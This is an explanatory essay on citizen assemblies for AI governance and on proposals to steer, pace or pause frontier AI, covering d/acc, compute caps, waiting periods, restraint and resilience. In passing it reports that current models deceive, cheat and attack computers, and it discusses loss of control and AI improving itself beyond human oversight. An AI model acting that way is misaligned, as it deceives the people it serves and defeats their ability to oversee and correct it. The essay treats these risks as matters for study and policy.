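In 2024, Taiwan consulted members of the public on how to respond to fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. Tang explains that the government texted 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, and then chose 447 people who matched the population statistically. They met online in groups of ten, and an AI system summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. Tang says a proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could accept it. This rule filtered out the most drastic ideas, but it also meant that one stubborn member could block a proposal the other nine wanted.

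Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly would draw its members from the whole world. If it had 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. China and the United States, the two countries in the AI race, would together hold only about a fifth of the seats, which would reassure other countries but probably not the US government.

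Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes how to reach a global assembly in stages, since there may not be time to do everything properly at the start:

- AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Models summarise the answers by region, which could produce a draft within months.
- People from different countries discuss and revise the draft together online, with AI systems moderating.
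- Countries hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

The United Nations would convene the concluding assembly. The UN has already set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is trying to make citizen deliberation part of such international talks.

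Landemore has evidence that the early stages are feasible. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week in 2025. She acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and she cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared. Models that summarised the world's answers could therefore distort them.

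The plan is also in tension with the independence that Landemore and Tang want. The companies whose pace is in dispute would collect the first answers, and the UN is accountable to national governments. The concluding assembly could correct a biased draft, but the draft would still influence what its members discussed. Members from autocracies might also be afraid to speak freely.

Tang also points out that even an assembly of 10,000 people leaves out nearly everyone. People who weren't chosen haven't heard the evidence, so they may see no reason to accept the result. Tang therefore wants the public to have other ways to take part, including local meetings whose findings reach the assembly.

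### Speed and competence

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that citizens' panels can keep up with technological change because organisers can reconvene them quickly, but its own examples are less encouraging. The 150 members of France's climate convention took about nine months, meeting on seven weekends, to produce 149 proposals. METR estimated that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models had doubled. At that pace, nine months brings as much progress as a year and a half did before. Members of a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI worried, in a report that EPFL published, that the technology was developing perhaps too rapidly for politics.

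AI can speed up parts of the process. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools helped the British government process answers from more than 100,000 people before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. But summarising opinions takes much less time than forming them, and people need time to question unfamiliar evidence.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests giving each task to the group suited to it. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, but badly suited to finding out why an AI system failed, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials have to act faster than an assembly can meet, but citizens can set limits on emergency powers in advance and judge afterwards whether officials respected them.

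In the superintelligence example, an assembly might decide this year that nobody may launch a system with more than a 2% risk of catastrophe. Specialists would estimate the risk when a system was ready, and officials could block the launch the same day. The assembly could take its time because it would set the limit before a quick decision was needed. This works only if people can foresee the decision, since the limit might not cover a danger nobody had considered.

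### Power to bind

An assembly's conclusions may also have no effect. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to a company deciding whether to train a stronger model.

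| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
| 1 | The company asks citizens for advice when it wishes and interprets the answer itself. |
| 2 | Citizens write a specific decision, and the company carries it out unless it uses an agreed procedure to change or veto it. |
| 3 | The citizens' decision is binding if it is feasible and within their remit. |
| 4 | The company commits in advance to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition is met, such as a model passing a test. |
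| 5 | Democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes take place. |

Anthropic's consultation of 1,000 Americans was arguably at level 1. The company used the results to train a research model, but included only one of the clauses in a model it released. President Macron promised the French convention more power, saying he would pass its proposals on "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

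A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. An assembly on AI would be an obvious target for manipulation by persuasive chatbots. One safeguard is to make a decision binding for only two years, or until AI reaches a certain capability, so that people can revisit it.

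Landemore doesn't expect her global assembly's conclusions to bind anyone legally. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries that ignored the assembly might lose their reputation, access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. These penalties would matter to a country that depends on others for computing power, but much less to the United States, which has the most. A norm that gains force over decades may also come too late for a technology that changes within months. On the Democracy Levels, the assembly would start at level 1.

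National governments could give an assembly's decisions more force. *Tech Policy Press' Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected council choose a few acceptable "constitutions" for AI models, and that companies adopt one to be eligible for federal contracts. Companies could still refuse by giving up those contracts. They shouldn't be free to refuse a limit on extinction risk, so a legislature would have to turn the citizens' decision on that limit into law.

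Under such a law, citizens chosen by lot could recommend how much risk is acceptable, elected legislators could enact a limit and answer for it at the next election, and courts could hear appeals from companies and from people those companies endanger. The companies would still supply much of the technical knowledge, but they would no longer set their own limits. Voters might still choose a looser limit than safety researchers want, and the law would bind only companies the country can regulate.

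## Can AI progress be steered or paced so that control and democracy keep up?

Citizens could govern AI progress through a legal limit on risk. Governments could also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, forbid some kinds of AI, slow the whole industry, or make society better able to withstand whatever companies build. Supporters of each approach hope to keep most of AI's benefits without losing control of it. The approaches differ in how much progress would be lost, who could stop development, and how well they work if a rival company or country ignores them.

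### Building the defences first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. It assumes that people will eventually invent most of what they can invent, so they may have more influence over the order of inventions than over which ones are eventually made.

Suppose AI that can design a deadly virus arrives in 2028, good defences against such viruses arrive in 2033, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then almost 10%. If governments brought the defences forward by three years, by paying for faster vaccine production and cleaner indoor air, the risk would fall to 4%. Delaying the AI by three years would reduce the risk just as much, but patients would wait longer for any medicines the same AI could design.

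Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a political programme in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, in answer to e/acc, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has mostly done enormous good, but thinks it matters which technologies people build. He particularly wants defences that work without a powerful authority to run them. He argues that people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a strong protector who might turn on them. His examples include air filtering, more secure software, and Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X when users who usually disagree find the correction helpful.

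This programme gives up very little progress, because it mostly redirects money and talent, and it doesn't require anyone to have the power to stop AI development. It also works without rivals' cooperation. An air filter in a school removes a virus no matter where the virus was designed. But some abilities are useful for both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief. Defences might also fail if a superintelligence used attacks nobody had prepared for.

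In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that AI might advance too fast for defences alone to keep up. He suggested making people liable for harm their AI does and, if that wasn't enough, building a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. The bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. This would be a large exception to decentralisation, but a narrow one, because the three bodies could halt AI but not direct it.

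### Stopping short of superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, would ban some kinds of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) traces the worst dangers to a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). Systems that lack one of these are easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a Go program may play brilliantly but can do nothing else. A system with all three properties at or above the best human level could replace people, and might improve itself until nobody could control it. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to obey the fern, the fern couldn't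 understand what the company was doing.

Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Companies report how much computing power they use to train and run large models.
- Governments cap that amount, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, which was more than any model had used when he wrote, and 10²⁰ a second for running a model.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties are liable for any harm these do, even if nobody was careless. A developer can escape this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
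- Developers need licences, and those who want to build the most capable systems have to guarantee safety and controllability in numbers before they start.

The second measure would prevent superintelligence, while the liability rules would make what Aguirre calls "Tool AI" more profitable to build. He thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023. If tools like AlphaFold can help biologists cure most diseases, the welfare argument for building superintelligence is much weaker.

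He admits that curing every disease would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can wait for safe superintelligence and almost everyone will still benefit, while a hasty mistake could be permanent. His claim that almost everyone will still benefit is roughly right for a short delay, but many people now alive would die during a wait of several decades.

Under this plan, legislators decide where AI development stops, and chips help enforce the decision. A chip can contain a lock that shuts the chip down unless it regularly receives permission to keep working, and several governments could share control of the key. One company makes the machines that print advanced chips and another makes most of those chips, so inspectors would need only a handful of firms to cooperate.

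A country could adopt the liability rules and licences on its own, but the ban on superintelligence needs rivals to join. Aguirre wants the United States and China to conclude that neither could control superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement with strong verification. Until they do, a country that stopped alone would have to trust that its rival would either fail to build superintelligence or recognize the danger and stop too.

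The cap would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If frontier AI followed the same trend, regulators would have to lower the cap tenfold every two and a half years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Models have become much more capable and autonomous since he wrote in March 2025, so a government that adopted his plan today might have to restrict systems people already rely on. Aguirre warns that withdrawing a system already in use is exceedingly difficult.

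### Four goals for governments

In a 2023 article, Bengio and Privitera propose a less restrictive approach. They want governments to support beneficial uses of existing AI, fund research on trustworthy AI, make AI oversight more democratic, and monitor and evaluate AI as it advances.

Under the first goal, faster adoption of AI would partly replace faster improvement. A clinic that has no diagnostic software gains more from last year's model than from a better one it can't afford. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4-generation models were enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. If he was right, governments could slow frontier AI development for quite a while without slowing the economy much. The argument is weaker for medicine, because diseases that today's AI can't help cure will keep killing people until something better arrives.

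The goals can also compete. Suppose an agency must certify a laboratory before the laboratory can train a new model, and a citizens' assembly must first advise on the conditions for certification. Better consultation makes oversight more democratic but takes longer, so companies may demand exemptions unless the assembly has settled general rules in advance.

Bengio and Privitera's plan would let governments stop development by refusing certificates and, in an emergency, agreeing on a temporary global pause. Beneficial uses and safety research are worth funding whatever rivals do, but certification binds only laboratories that need the government's permission, and a global pause requires cooperation that may be missing. The plan therefore needs a way to slow frontier development, which Amodei has tried to supply.

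### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves, without ending its development. In the September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on AI progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The second step needs government support because some cooperation between competitors may be illegal.

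Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and would also give the public time to deliberate.

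In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them for Newsweek:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
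- Independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
- The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could stop development by blocking a model's release, internal use or even training, but only through a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports this power but thinks regulators can't avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, nevertheless prefers government decisions to trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own gains.

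Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as adding that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules. This would give people several ways to challenge a company and make it harder for one captured agency to protect it.

### How much time would pacing buy?

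The speed limit in the fourth principle could take the form of a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model would make research *g* times as fast, the delay is

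*w* · (1 − 1/*g*)

because work that takes *w* days with the old model would take only *w*/*g* days with the new one. When a new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait delays progress by 12 days. When it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. The rule thus slows AI most when self-improvement is fastest. If only the newest model could build its successor, six generations would need at least 360 days of waiting, however quickly each one worked.

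More detailed estimates are also well short of a year or two. Lifland predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies even to small improvements. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. All these forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, but nobody has offered a model in which the initial waiting period produces a two-year delay. Amodei would let a regulator lengthen that period substantially.

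Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because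 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks may be a real sacrifice for one company in a close race and still give everyone else almost no extra time.

Critics think pacing of this kind is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h in thick fog. He first read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's concern didn't lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

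Even a year's delay might be easy to justify to people alive today. In Bostrom's launch model, with the more realistic death rate and a starting risk of 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.4%. Pacing could achieve that reduction if companies used the year for safety work, but if they used it to prepare a bigger training run, people would lose a year of benefits and face no less risk.

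### Rivals who don't slow down

Amodei wants to make pacing compulsory because a single company that defects could endanger everyone. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* earlier proposed voluntary speed limits, which a company could break if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. AI companies tend to consider themselves more careful than their rivals, so several might invoke this exception at once. Within one country, a law would remove most of the temptation for companies to break their limits.

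Passing such a law may take time even with Democrats in control of Congress. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate after seeing the consequences of their inaction.

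American law wouldn't bind China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only the United States paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, since they would eventually overtake American ones. Amodei would protect America's lead by keeping export controls, preventing China from renting data centres remotely, and stopping companies from training their models on the answers of better ones. Even with these measures, a slowdown could last no longer than that lead.

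Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan gives up more progress than Amodei's, but it would show China that American leaders took the danger seriously. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Their disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take, which people can't settle by choosing between democracy and progress.

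### When is restraint worth having?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) separates the ability to slow AI down from the decision to do so, and calls creating that ability "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that safe development depends on making progress in safety, measuring risk well, and being able to hold AI back when necessary.

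The ability to pause AI development is valuable because nobody knows whether society will need it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers first get two more years. Without the ability to pause, society faces that 20% risk. Always pausing for two years would avoid the catastrophe, but the delay would be unnecessary 80% of the time. With a perfect test for danger, society could pause only when necessary, for an average delay of about five months. If the test caught only half the dangerous cases, a 10% risk would remain, so better measurement can matter as much as the ability to pause.

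Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would use a good deal of restraint as AI became extremely powerful. But he worries about how this would work in practice, especially between countries. Governments can monitor large collections of chips, but stopping people from thinking of better algorithms would be much harder. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape an agreement become more dangerous.

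Restarting development could be harder than stopping it. An international body that forbids all new models needs to know only whether somebody is training one. If it approves safe models, its inspectors need to understand them, and countries may have to share valuable secrets. Carlsmith worries that this could centralise AI development and concentrate power, and that a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian states an advantage. Restraint is therefore most likely to help when the danger is serious, the extra time leads to better safety research, and those who can stop AI are subject to checks.

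### Making society more resilient

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put much less weight on controlling the frontier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They point to a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

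If the three researchers are right, institutions have more time to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means, for example, that a hospital can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, or that a welfare agency has enough staff to correct a program's mistakes. It includes the technical defences that Buterin wants but also depends on courts, schools and newspapers.

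Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands can make society more fragile. If everyone relies on three companies to prevent misuse, one theft or one corrupt executive can defeat the whole system. Separate defences spread across many institutions would limit the damage. They would also be more democratic, because citizens have more influence over their local hospital than over a secret laboratory.

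The plan gives up almost no progress at the frontier, and a country can benefit from it even if no other country adopts it. However, society has no special means of stopping development. Courts and regulators could still act against particular uses, but a company might train a very dangerous model before anyone outside it had a reason to intervene.

Resilience is therefore a better answer to fraud, job losses and ordinary cyberattacks than to a rapid seizure of power. Training judges or replacing insecure software also takes years. If AI automated its own research and improved greatly within months, reforms adequate for slow adoption could arrive too late. Pacing AI progress would allow more time for these reforms, so someone unsure whether Kapoor and colleagues are right about the speed of change has a reason to want both pacing and resilience.

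### How a pause can go wrong

Restraint can also damage the values it is meant to protect. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Poor rules may slow useful products without reducing the serious risks. A failed campaign could discredit those who warned of danger, or provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers.

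A pause in AI development would be most dangerous to democracy if it exempted national security. Work would move from companies to the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and researchers might concentrate on weapons. A coup would also become easier. Enforcing the pause could leave behind a powerful control apparatus that governments then use for other purposes.

Pausing the largest training runs may not stop chips and algorithms from improving. Suppose these improvements together make training six times as effective each year. After a two-year pause on new models, developers could make a 36-fold jump at once, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the stages in between. A pause could also last too long. Bostrom compares a government that keeps postponing a launch to a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water a little later.

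Bostrom considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is a pause of this kind, and the estimate of two to three days shows its weakness. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of militarisation and abuse. An international ban could also cover armies, but some countries might cheat, and the ban might become permanent or require a dangerous amount of global power. Bostrom suggests that limited agreements, such as a joint suspension of large training runs for a fixed period with inspections, might avoid some of these problems.

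Supporters of restraint can meet several of the objections by designing the rules well. A law can cover the armed forces and expire unless parliament renews it. Lifland favours capping the computing power companies use for AI research. This would slow the search for better algorithms as well as limit the size of new models, so capabilities would jump less when the limits ended. Slowing development, unlike halting it, also lets society adapt to successive models. A government might still disobey its own law, and military exemptions are especially likely when countries distrust each other. But racing can also put powerful AI in military hands, so this objection is a reason to avoid a badly designed pause and doesn't show that going faster is safer.

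### Does safety require constant surveillance?

Bostrom describes a harder problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have survived.

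The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Today, no state can reliably prevent every small group from doing something nearly everyone condemns, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, so if millions could build a black-ball technology, somebody probably would.

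One way to prevent this would be to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which people wear devices with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials check what it finds. He doesn't recommend this outright, and he recognises that a tyrant could use it. But if it were the only way to survive, a liberal would have to either accept the loss of privacy or defend a freedom that would soon get everyone killed.

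Aguirre replies that preventing superintelligence doesn't yet require such intrusion. Governments could monitor a few chip firms and data centres and leave ordinary people alone. Inspectors could receive only measurements of computing power, without seeing the data or models, and anyone could examine the monitoring software to confirm this. He still expects privacy objections. He accepts that government control over computing would resemble nationalisation, but he prefers that to a merger of the government's and AI companies' most powerful systems.

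This reply works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. If the 2.5-fold yearly improvement applied to frontier AI, then in about seven and a half years a task that takes a thousand chips today would need only one, even if the chips themselves never improved. Monitoring that now stops at data centres would then have to extend to small offices and eventually to homes. Liberals who accept this monitoring today have a strong reason to use the time to build defences, so that fewer AI abilities require surveillance later.

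Buterin's approach addresses the same problem by strengthening defences. If clean air and fast vaccines made a home-made virus fairly harmless, the state would have less need to watch everyone who might make one. Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true of some technology, since defence may not always be possible. But an invention is a black ball only if nothing else protects people from it, so every good defence makes the panopticon harder to justify.

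A country could combine these proposals by building defences and reforming its institutions while it paces frontier AI development. The table compares what each proposal would do on its own.

| Proposal | Progress it gives up | Who can stop development | If a rival doesn't join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences first (d/acc) | Very little; money and talent shift towards protection | Nobody in the basic version; three international bodies in Buterin's emergency version | Most defences still work, but the emergency halt fails if a rival has chips without the lock |
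| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Superintelligence, and whatever cures only it could find soon | Legislatures, licensing agencies and courts, with locks on chips | Liability and licences still work at home, but the rival may build superintelligence |
| Bengio and Privitera's four goals | Some speed at the frontier while governments certify laboratories | Governments, under more democratic oversight | Useful applications and research continue, but a global pause fails |
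| Pacing (Amodei) | Days or months under the first steps; a year or two if stricter limits follow | Companies for now; a government agency under the proposed law | The slowdown can last only as long as the lead over the rival |
| Resilience (Kapoor and colleagues) | Almost none | Nobody has a general power to stop it; courts and regulators can restrict particular uses | It still protects the country, except perhaps from a sudden and decisive advance |
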